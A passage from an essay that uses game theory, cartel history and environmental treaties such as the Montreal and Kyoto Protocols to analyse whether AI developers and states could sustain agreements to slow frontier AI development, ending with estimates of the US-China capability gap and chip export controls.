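If leads are temporary, punishment is still possible but comes later. Suppose the rival needs two periods to notice a defection and three more to catch up. For the defector, this is much like a lag of five periods, and 0.9⁵ is 0.59, so pacing still holds. Amodei's remark that the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart suggests that leads have been temporary so far. But people who expect AI to speed up its own development think this could change, and an agreement could begin to fail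 as soon as the parties believed this, even if they were wrong.

Cooperation under the grim trigger also requires some chance, in every period, that another will follow. If both developers know that period ten is the last, neither can punish a defection in it, so both race. Since they will race in period ten regardless, the threat of doing so can't deter a defection in period nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

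### What the folk theorem promises

The grim trigger is one of many arrangements that repetition makes possible. According to the folk theorem, patient players can sustain any average payoffs the game is able to produce, as long as each player gets more than it could secure with the others doing their worst. (Game theorists knew the result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it, hence the name.)

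In the game above, a developer can always secure 1 by racing. Both developers can therefore average 3 in equilibrium. But in another equilibrium, the first developer races every other period while the second always paces, so the first averages about 4 and the second about 1.5. The second developer accepts this because it would get only 1 if the arrangement collapsed.

Permanent racing is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the folk theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the parties will reach. In its standard form, the theorem also assumes that each player can see what the others have done. So it contradicts the strong thesis that agreements among rivals can never bind, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular agreement will.

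### Punishment by mistake

Rivals often have only rough evidence of each other's conduct. A firm in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to keep prices high, may notice that the market price has fallen without knowing whether another member has secretly sold more or customers have bought less. Similarly, when a developer's new model is surprisingly good, its rivals may not know whether the developer broke a limit on training runs or found a better algorithm that the agreement allows.

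Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled how cartels police themselves when members cannot tell whether a low price is due to cheating or weak demand. The firms start a price war whenever the price falls too low, whatever the cause. The economist George Stigler had argued in 1964 that price wars were a sign of cartels collapsing under secret cheating. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, explain that later theorists drew the opposite conclusion, that occasional price wars stop members from cheating.

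Suppose our two developers share an alarm that goes off in 80% of the periods in which one of them races and in 10% of those in which both pace. With δ at 0.9, the grim trigger still deters defection, but the first false alarm, which comes after ten periods on average, ends cooperation forever. As a result, the developers average about 2.05 per period, instead of the 3 they would get with a perfect alarm.

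Shorter punishments are better if they still deter defection. If both developers race for two periods after an alarm and then go back to pacing, their payoffs average about 2.7. A defector gains 2 immediately, but the extra risk of an alarm lowers its later payoffs by just over 2, so the threat is barely enough to deter it. A one-period punishment would lower those payoffs by only about 1.2, and both developers would defect.

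Neither party defects in the two-period version, so every punishment falls on innocent parties, and both know it. They must still punish, because an alarm with no consequences would not deter anyone. This might be very hard politically, because a government would have to resume racing, at some danger to its own citizens, over a violation it believed had probably not happened.

### Punishment that hurts the punisher

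Even when a developer is certain that its rival defected, punishing the rival by racing forever gives the punisher 1 per period when it could have 3. The defector can propose that they both go back to pacing, and both would gain by agreeing. The threat therefore does little to deter a developer that expects its rival to forgive it.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, are sceptical of such threats for this reason. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its possible futures is worse for both players than another of its possible futures. The grim trigger fails this test because both players prefer the future in which nobody has defected.

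Farrell conjectured in 1983 that no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could survive renegotiation. *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, a short paper published in 1989, disproved this conjecture, and Farrell and Maskin's article reaches the same conclusion. Cooperation can survive if punishing a defection benefits the punisher. As punishment, the defector holds back while its rival races.

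Suppose δ is 0.9 and the penance lasts one period. The defector gains 2 by racing. In the next period it gets 0 instead of 3, a loss worth 2.7 today, so defecting leaves it worse off. If it refused the penance, it would get 1 instead of 0, but it would still have to do the penance a period later. The rival gets 5 during the penance, so it has no incentive to forgive.

Penance is less effective when the deal is very uneven. A party that already gets most of the benefits is hard to reward for punishing the other. In Farrell and Maskin's model of two firms that compete on price, the firms can share the full monopoly profit and survive renegotiation only if each gets at least about 32% of it. In a variant of stone, paper, scissors that they also examine, no cooperation survives at all. Such games are rare, however. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated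 Games*, show that almost every two-player game has an efficient equilibrium that passes the weak test, as long as the players are patient enough. (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a mistake in one of the original proofs and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The penance example does not depend on that proof.)

An AI developer that violated an agreement could do penance by holding back its next model while its rival releases one. It might accept this to restore an agreement it values, but only if it expects that it can catch up afterwards. If a few months' lead could be decisive, neither side could safely do penance.

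### More than two parties

Larger groups need more patience. Levenstein and Suslow illustrate this with a market in which a firm that undercuts the others takes the whole monopoly profit for one period, after which the cartel collapses and profits disappear. If n firms share the monopoly profit equally and the cartel could go on forever, each prefers to stay loyal only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. It rises because each firm's share of the profit shrinks as the group grows, while the reward for cheating stays the same.

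Larger groups also find it harder to know whom to punish. In the earlier example, each of five developers gives up 3 to pace, which adds 1 to everyone's payoff. If one of them secretly races, the total benefit falls by a fifth. In a group of fifty it would fall by a fiftieth, which the others could easily attribute to chance. Even if they were sure somebody had defected, they might not know who, and if they all went back to racing, they would punish the loyal members along with the defector.

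Even when the other developers know who defected, they may not punish it. If the fifth developer openly races, the other four still get 1 each by pacing and would get 0 if they all stopped, so they would rather tolerate the defector than carry out a threat to stop. A penalty aimed only at the defector, such as cutting off its supply of chips, avoids this problem if the others can impose it without too much harm to themselves.

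### How long cartels last

Cartels are a good test of this theory because each member would profit from secretly undercutting the agreed price. The international cartels of the early twentieth century are especially useful because no court would enforce their contracts, even though the contracts were legal in many countries. Their members were therefore in much the same position as states that sign a treaty.

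In the studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, the average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the sample. About half broke up within five years, and 12% to 37% lasted ten years or more. A cartel in aluminium phosphide collapsed within a year in 1990 after a major producer refused to raise its prices. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down. Rivals can therefore sometimes keep an agreement without a higher authority, though a cartel can exist on paper for years with little effect on prices.

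The evidence on what ends cartels is less clear. In nineteen detailed case studies, new competitors ended just over a third of the cartel episodes, failed bargaining ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than one in ten. But in larger samples of international cartels, researchers attributed between 24% and 59% of breakdowns to cheating or disagreement. The real gap is smaller, because the larger samples count secret cheating and open quarrels over market shares together.

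Neither set of figures shows how often cheating would destroy a cartel if its members did nothing to prevent it. Industries that cannot control cheating may never form a lasting cartel, and failed attempts leave few records. Scholars disagree about the American railway cartels of the nineteenth century. The economist Paul MacAvoy argued that they failed because they could not stop their members from cheating.

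Better evidence comes from a case in which punishment suddenly became impossible. Dow, an American chemical company, had agreed with German bromine producers to stay out of certain markets. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer retaliate, and Dow began to sell in the markets reserved for them. The agreement had therefore kept Dow from making sales it wanted, but only while the Germans could punish it.

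Patience seems to matter too, though the evidence is mixed. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 cartels that the American government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high. High rates make future profits worth less today, which lowers the discount factor δ. Their earlier study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), did not find this effect for market interest rates.

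The theory is less good at predicting how cartels punish cheating. According to Levenstein and Suslow, successful cartels rarely relied on price wars. They preferred to make cheating visible through joint sales offices or regular reports, and they often settled violations with compensation. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that exceeded its quota one year had to buy the next year from a member that had sold less than its quota. This closely resembles Farrell and Maskin's penance, since the violator pays and the injured party profits.

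Cartels also learned from failure. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before forming a cartel with better controls in 1894, and another, founded in 1906, lasted fifty years. AI developers may have much less time to learn this way. Citric acid producers who misjudged an agreement could try again a few years later, and none of them could have become strong enough in the meantime to do without the others.

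### Punishment in the laboratory

Companies and governments sometimes punish even when it doesn't pay. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether ordinary people would punish free riders at their own expense in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000) and *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002). In the 2002 experiment, four people each received 20 units of money and could put any amount into a common project. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 but the contributor got back only 0.4. If everyone contributed everything, each ended up with 32 units, but someone who contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything got 44.

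In some rounds, members could see what the others had contributed and pay 1 unit to take 3 away from someone. Fehr and Gächter changed the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice, which meant a punisher could never benefit if the target behaved better later. More than 80% of the participants still punished someone at least once, although a selfish player would not have done so. In the last round with punishment, about three quarters contributed 15 units or more, while in the last round without it, about three quarters contributed 5 or less. In the earlier experiments, some groups stayed together, and these came close to full cooperation when members could punish each other.

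People are willing to punish defectors at a loss to themselves, which makes their threats more credible than those of the purely self-interested players in Farrell and Maskin's model. It is less clear that a company's board or a government would do the same, since it may have billions at stake and time to calculate the loss.

People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar experiment in sixteen cities around the world, reported in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In some cities, many participants paid to punish people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Some of this was probably revenge by free riders who had been punished earlier and guessed that the high contributors were responsible. With punishment available, average contributions were 18 units out of 20 in Boston but less than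 6 in Athens. Participants punished cooperators more often in societies where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak.

A developer accused of racing could retaliate against whoever exposed it, or accuse a compliant rival in return. The American sugar refiners' cartel dealt with this problem by letting its trade association, the Sugar Institute, hear the accused firm's defence. Levenstein and Suslow report that even when the refiners found violations, they mostly ignored or matched them, and seldom let cooperation collapse.

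## How many parties join and how much they promise

If an agreement can survive the loss of a member, every member has a reason to leave. In the earlier example of five developers, four would keep pacing even if the fifth openly raced, so the fifth had no reason to come back. Economists who study environmental treaties have worked out how many parties such an agreement can keep.

Economists who model international environmental agreements look for a stable coalition, a group that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces these two conditions to a 1983 paper on price-fixing cartels. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, applied them to pollution that crosses borders and found that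 stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that when many countries share a resource, agreements do little to improve on what the countries would do separately, and that large coalitions form mainly when full cooperation would add little anyway. In the early models, typically two or three countries join.

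### A coalition among ten

Suppose ten actors can each hold back, and an actor that does so loses c = 10. Whenever one holds back, each of the ten gains b, including the one that held back. If b is less than 10, no actor holds back alone, because it would lose more than it gained. Members of an agreement do what is best for them as a group, so k members hold back if kb > c. The stable coalition has the smallest k that meets this condition.

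If b is 3, three members are too few, because each act of holding back would bring them 9 together and cost 10. With four members, each act brings them 12 together, so they hold back. Each member gets 4 × 3 − 10 = 2, while each of the six outsiders gets 12. If a member left, the other three would stop holding back and the leaver would get 0 instead of 2, so it stays. An outsider that joined would get 5 × 3 − 10 = 5 instead of 12, so it stays out. The total for all ten parties is 4 × 2 + 6 × 12 = 80. If all ten held back, each would get 30 − 10 = 20, for a total of 200.

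If b is 6, two members are enough, because each again gets 2 × 6 − 10 = 2. Each of the eight outsiders gets 12. If either member left, the other would stop and both would get 0. An outsider that joined would get 3 × 6 − 10 = 8 instead of 12. The group's total is 2 × 2 + 8 × 12 = 100, whereas full cooperation would give each actor 50 and the group 500.

| Benefit b to each actor | Actors that hold back | Total secured | Total possible | Share |
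|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| 11 | 10, without any agreement | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

Every actor that holds back adds the same amount to the total, so the share secured equals the share of actors that hold back. Fewer join as the stakes (b) rise because a coalition keeps its members only if losing any one of them would make it collapse. When b is 3, the fourth member stays because the other three would stop holding back if it left. When b is 6, the other three would keep holding back, so the fourth could leave and still benefit from their restraint.

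The first row illustrates Barrett's finding. All ten actors join, but the whole agreement is worth only 10. In the last row, each actor gains more from its own restraint than it loses, so nobody needs an agreement.

Even the small coalition can be hard to start. When b is 3, an actor that joins a group of one or two changes nothing, because the group is still too small to act. Many treaties address this by taking effect only once enough countries have ratified them.

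### Changing the assumptions

These results assume that the actors choose once, are identical, cannot pay one another and cannot punish anyone for staying out.

In the simple model, an actor considering leaving expects everyone else to stay. Grabisch and colleagues describe 2006 work by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis in which countries anticipate how others will react. Suppose b is 3 and eight actors have joined, so each gets 14. A member that leaves gets 21 at first, but others follow until only four remain, and the first to leave ends up with 12. If it foresees this, it stays, and the eight members secure 160 of the possible 200. With b at 6, all ten can stay together, but only narrowly, since each gets 50 by staying and a member that leaves ends up with 48 after one more follows. Foresight can therefore reverse the result that higher stakes shrink the coalition, provided that every member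 predicts the others' reactions correctly.

*Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts the thesis that only small coalitions are stable with the more optimistic thesis that all countries can cooperate. The optimistic result follows if a single departure destroys the whole agreement. All ten actors then stay, because each gets 20 under the agreement and nothing if it collapses. But with b at 3, nine actors could continue without the tenth and get 17 each, so their threat to stop is hard to believe. Repeated interaction doesn't necessarily help either. In a second model, Barrett let countries meet indefinitely but ruled out punishments they would all prefer to call off, and large groups still achieved little.

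Economists disagree about whether agreements achieve more when the parties' costs and benefits differ. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which deals with space debris, builds on research suggesting that such differences can make self-enforcing coalitions larger and more useful. But Grabisch and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which coalitions grew large only by including countries that contributed little, so emissions hardly fell further.

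Payments can secure more restraint. Suppose b is 3 and the four members offer to pay the six outsiders to hold back. An outsider that accepts loses 7, since it gives up 10 and gets back 3 from its own restraint. That restraint is worth 12 to the four members together, so they can pay each outsider 7 and still raise their own payoffs from 2 to 9.5. The total payoff for all ten parties reaches 200. But each outsider then gets 27, so each of the four would rather receive payments than make them. Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments can bring in more countries, possibly all of them, but only with some form of commitment.

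Suppose instead that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that an outsider loses 1 for every member as a result. With four members, an outsider gets 12 − 4 = 8, which is still better than the 5 it would get by joining. With eight members, it gets 24 − 8 = 16 outside and 17 inside, so it joins, and the last actor follows. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, compares joining under such sanctions to a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. If an outsider loses 2 per member, the first four members are enough to bring in everyone else. The example leaves out the members' own losses from the sanction, which may be enough to stop them from using it.

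A charge for leaving has a similar effect. When b is 3, a member that leaves a full agreement gains 7, so a charge of more than 7 would keep it in. Grabisch and colleagues find that exit costs can produce larger stable coalitions. But countries may be slower to join an agreement that is expensive to leave, and someone has to collect the charge.

### Participation and depth

Negotiators can also attract more members by asking less of them. Participation means the number and importance of the actors that join, and depth means how much the agreement changes what they would otherwise do.

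Suppose ten countries negotiate a treaty under which each member cuts its emissions by d units. Each unit cut costs a country 1 more than it gets back. The most reluctant country will accept a net cost of at most 1, the next at most 2, and so on up to 10. A treaty that asks for d units therefore attracts 11 − d members.

| Cut per member | Members | Total cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
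| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

In the table, a treaty that every country signs achieves the same total as a promise that only one country is willing to make, and the treaty that achieves the most leaves out four countries.

Climate diplomacy has produced treaties that require little of their parties. By 2008, almost every country had joined the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change, and all of them complied with it, but it didn't require them to reduce their emissions. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty must achieve participation, compliance and depth (how much the parties promise) at once, and that improving one usually makes the others harder to achieve. For instance, adding penalties may lead the parties to ask for weaker promises so that they never incur them.

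Negotiators made this trade over the Kyoto Protocol, which added emission limits to the Convention in 1997. After the United States refused to ratify it, Canada and Japan worried that polluting industries would move abroad. They agreed to ratify only if they could count a generous amount of the carbon absorbed by their forests and land towards their targets. The concession kept both countries in the treaty but reduced what it would achieve.

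### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 seems to have avoided this trade-off. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. These include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. The table draws mainly on Barrett's article and Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), so most of its figures stop between 2004 and 2008.

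| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | CFCs down 50% by 1998; a full phase-out agreed in 1990 | Industrialised countries' emissions down about 5% on average in 2008–12 |
| Membership | 183 countries, rich and poor, with limits for all | More than 130 countries, with no limits for developing ones |
| Refusals and withdrawals | No withdrawals | The United States refused to ratify; Canada later withdrew |
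| Trade measures | Ban on trade in the chemicals with non-parties | None against non-parties |
| Payments to poorer countries | A fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007 | Credits for individual projects |
| Substitutes | Well advanced by 1986 | Costly, and needed throughout the economy |
| Measured emissions | Ozone-depleting chemicals down more than 95% | Global carbon dioxide up 32% from 1988 to 2004 |

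The last row exaggerates the difference between the treaties, because Kyoto's limits did not apply until 2008. National figures are more informative. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were 25% above it. Russia had promised only to stay within its 1990 level, and its emissions were already 29% below that after its economy shrank. It could sell the unused allowance to other countries, which could then use it to meet their targets without any reduction in total emissions.

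Sunstein attributes much of the contrast to what the United States expected to gain. In the late 1980s, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion. The agency put the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer, at $1,373 billion if the United States acted alone and $3,575 billion if other countries joined. Even if these estimates were far too high, the United States matched the last row of the ten-actor table, where an actor gains from restraint whatever the others do. It had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Prominent studies suggested that the United States would lose from the Kyoto Protocol even if every party complied. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, estimated much greater damage from warming, but the studies that shaped American policy did not. A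 country that expects to lose from full cooperation won't sign unless others pay it or threaten it.

However, the United States could not have protected the ozone layer for long by acting alone. Sunstein reports estimates that by 2100 the layer would shrink by 50% without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the treaty. Others were less keen to act. The European Community wanted to freeze CFC emissions rather than cut them by half. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of the world's CFCs. Poorer countries saw too little benefit to cut their use without help.

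The treaty's design dealt with several of these problems. Poorer countries got ten extra years before their cuts began, and rich countries covered the poorer countries' compliance costs. The trade ban left countries outside the treaty little chance to profit by making CFCs for members. Such a shift of harmful activity to countries without limits is called leakage. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, had warned about it and wanted as many countries as possible to take part. The company also stood to sell substitutes in every country that gave up CFCs. According to a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, the trade sanctions applied once enough countries had signed, so staying out became more costly as membership grew.

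Kyoto's main penalty was much weaker and was never legally binding. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But that country also had to agree to its next limit, so it could insist on a generous one or refuse to take part.

Barrett argues that Montreal's design made a huge difference, though he concedes that the treaty's starting conditions were unusually favourable. The evidence that the trade ban worked is indirect, because the parties never had to impose it. Barrett thinks the threat alone changed countries' behaviour, but some of them might have joined without it, for the money or because substitutes were becoming cheap. Sunstein accepts that some countries would have cut less or not at all without the treaty. In a response summarised with a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison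 played down the differences between the two problems.

Self-interest probably explains why the United States led, and the Montreal Protocol's design helps to explain why so many others followed. But that design was possible partly because ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change. Customs officers can look for a few chemicals and the products that contain them. Montreal's negotiators considered also banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, but their experts found this unfeasible. A climate treaty would need that kind of ban to prevent leakage, since nearly every factory uses energy. Copying Montreal's terms into the Kyoto Protocol would therefore not have been enough, although Barrett thinks a separate treaty modeled on Montreal might have better controlled some of the industrial gases that Kyoto covers.

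### Few developers, two leading states

AI has far fewer important actors than climate change does. With b at 6 and c at 10, the stable coalition has two members, which secures 20% of the possible gain among ten actors and 40% among five developers. If there are only two states, the coalition includes both and secures the whole gain, because each knows that the other will stop holding back if it leaves. Barrett warned in his 1999 paper that there is a huge difference between a prisoner's dilemma with two players and one with three.

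The case for starting with the United States and China is therefore strong. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, treats both countries' membership as necessary for any agreement to work. Other states could join later, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, suggests attracting them with a share of AI resources and technology or with access to the members' markets. These incentives resemble the Montreal Protocol's fund and trade ban. But AI developers have nothing as convenient as DuPont's substitutes, which let the company give up a dangerous product and earn money from its replacement.

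The model also leaves out an important part of AI competition, which is that outsiders can gain at members' expense. An outsider to a pollution treaty enjoys cleaner air, but a developer that stays out of an agreement to pace development can also take the members' customers and perhaps a decisive lead. Each member that holds back makes staying out more profitable. If the potential gain is large enough, even two states may be unable to sustain an agreement.

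A coalition's stability also depends on members keeping their promises. In the model, a member can leave but cannot cheat, and everyone sees a departure immediately. Real developers can race in secret while remaining members. With only a few parties, it is easier to work out who cheated, but the cheater's head start may be just as large. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on monitoring AI chips, assesses the stability of an AI agreement largely by how much the first defector improves its chance of winning the race.

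Making a deal takes effort even in a small group. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models cooperation between AI companies and finds that having few companies makes partners easier to identify and violations easier to notice. But each pair must still agree on how to share intellectual property, write a contract without revealing commercial secrets and arrange to check compliance. Five developers dealing in pairs would need ten such deals. A common agreement or a trusted intermediary could reduce the number, but the companies would still have to agree on what information each may see.

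Having only a few parties does not ensure that they settle on restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can get stuck in a race that neither prefers, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Roussel and colleagues note that more than two states might become able to develop superintelligence, and they expect additional players to make a moratorium rational in fewer cases. If a third state appears in the example with b at 6, the agreement between the first two remains stable but secures 67% of the possible gain instead of 100%. The third state has no reason to join, because it gets 12 outside the agreement and would get only 8 inside.

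## Actors outside the agreement

In that example, the third state reduces the agreement's possible value by only a third. Other outcomes depend on a single actor, and for those, one outsider can eliminate all of an agreement's value.

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it, is the sum of what each person provides. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) analysed two other rules. The smallest contribution determines what everyone gets under the weakest-link rule, and the largest does under the best-shot rule. Barrett drew a similar distinction between states' efforts in *Why Cooperate?*. Slowing climate change takes the combined efforts of many countries, but Monaco's contribution makes little difference. Eradicating polio requires every country to take part, while a single country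 with the right missile could protect all the others by deflecting an asteroid.

If six countries emit equal amounts of pollution and five of them stop, total emissions fall by 83%. But if six landowners each maintain a stretch of the same sea wall and only five repair theirs, the sea still comes in through the sixth stretch.

The date when someone first builds superintelligence depends on the most capable developer, so building it is a best-shot problem. Delaying that date is a weakest-link problem, because the developer that holds back least determines when it comes.

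Hirshleifer found that people undersupply a public good less under the weakest-link rule than under the other two, and Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. People can't free ride when their own shortfall lowers what everyone gets. But this helps only if everyone wants the good. A developer that would rather win the race than see it delayed isn't free riding, and knowing that its choice is decisive won't change its mind.

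### Six actors and a 5% risk

The risk of an accident usually falls between the case where every actor's precautions add up and the case where the least careful actor determines the outcome. Suppose six actors each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and an agreement reduces that chance to zero for any actor it binds.

| Actors bound | Chance of disaster within a year | Within ten years |
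|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5% | 95% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 87% |
| 4 | 9.8% | 64% |
| 5 | 5% | 40% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

An agreement among five of six actors removes four fifths of the risk in the first year but little more than half over ten years, because the sixth actor takes the same chance again every year. The first actor to join lowers the ten-year risk by about 3 percentage points, and the sixth lowers it by 40. The longer an agreement has to last, the more it resembles a weakest-link problem, in which the outcome depends on the least cooperative actor.

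The result also holds only if the accidents are independent. If all six actors rely on the same flawed safety method and would fail in the same year, the yearly risk is 5% whether none or five of them join the agreement.

If the sixth actor is certain to go ahead, the agreement provides only lead time, the months or years that the sixth actor needs to catch up with the parties.

### Outsiders who mean well

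Outsiders do not have to be selfish to undo an agreement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who each have the power to do something that affects everyone. They all want the common good, but each has to estimate whether the action would do more good than harm. It takes only one mistaken estimate for the action to happen. If each of N agents has a probability p of judging a harmful action to be beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

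1 − (1 − p)^N

The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. In its main example, the true value of the action is −1, and the agents' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one agent wrongly acts is 16% with one agent, about 50% with four, and 65% with six. One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have brought in rabbits, but his decision alone was enough to cause harm.

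An agreement that bound four of the six agents, chosen at random, would lower the chance that at least one acts from 65% to 29%. But agents who think the action is harmful will readily promise not to take it, while those who think it is beneficial will refuse. The agreement then binds only agents who would have held back anyway, and the chance stays at 65%. A developer may sincerely think the danger is exaggerated and so stay out of an agreement to pace AI, but its refusal is some evidence that it is the one the others most needed to bind.

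Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents make themselves less likely to act alone. One way is for each agent to assume that it is the most optimistic of the group and to act only if its estimate of the action's value is well above zero. Under the paper's assumptions, the best threshold for a group of four is 1, which cuts the chance of a mistake in the example from 50% to about 9%. The agents don't need to talk to each other, but they do need to follow the rule, and an outsider that trusts its own judgement has little reason to follow it.

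*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The curse can also work in reverse, when any one agent can block something good. Waiting for every outsider to join an agreement gives each of them a veto. If a treaty takes effect only once all six states have ratified it, and each state has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the treaty will fail 65% of the time.

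### How far behind the outsiders are

If the leading American developers agreed to slow down, those outside the agreement would include Chinese companies and anyone able to download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers. An agreement with any one of them would achieve little, though the Chinese government could perhaps bind them all.

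The lead over these outsiders is a matter of months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In May 2026, it put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber skills higher, at six to seven months in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's AI safety institute had found a gap of four to seven months in the same field.

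Estimates for a single model can differ just as much. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put its own V4 model three to six months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Pro version in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so all these figures largely describe the same gap. Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate for late 2026, since the four-month figure is older and the recent ones are mostly higher.

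Some sources report a smaller gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. That percentage cannot be converted into months, because a small difference in scores can take a long time to close. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, reported that China was ahead on some measures. The magazine had seven American and Chinese models build a website for a fictional coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, built its site for $11.91, while Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99. Cost matters to a business choosing a model, but a task that most models complete cannot show which is the most capable.

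Public tests can also make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. All these comparisons leave out models that developers use internally but have not released, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than it looks.

Even a follower many months behind can do damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall the copies of an open one, and users can remove its safeguards.

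### Using up the lead

A seven-month gap means the followers are where the leaders were seven months ago. The followers will take seven months to reach the leaders' current position only if they advance as fast as the leaders did.

Suppose the leaders are seven months ahead and the followers keep advancing at the leaders' original pace. If the leaders stop completely, the followers catch up after seven months. If the leaders continue at half speed, the followers catch up after fourteen months, at a level the leaders would otherwise have reached in seven. In both cases the world gets the next dangerous capability seven months later than it otherwise would. A gentler slowdown spreads the delay over a longer period but doesn't add to it, unless the followers slow down too. Amodei accepted this limit in his first essay, where he wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese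 projects will pull ahead (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

The followers may well advance more slowly once the leaders hold back, because much of what they know comes from the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread when researchers gossip, change jobs or reconstruct a method from public information. Sometimes knowing that another company has succeeded is enough. If the leaders discover less or keep more secret, the followers have less to learn from them. A follower that could advance only half as fast on its own would need fourteen months to close a seven-month gap.

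Training a model of a given capability takes less computing power every year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the American research institute MIRI, estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability halves every two to three months. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. Four halvings, which would take about eight to twelve months, would make up for that difference. This assumes that both countries devote the same share of their computing power to training, and that efficiency would keep improving as fast if the leaders stopped contributing to it.

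### Chips and copying

If the leaders can hold back only as long as their lead lasts, they have a reason to lengthen that lead. The American government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Amodei wants the restrictions to continue while the government seeks an agreement on safety. American companies are also trying to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one.

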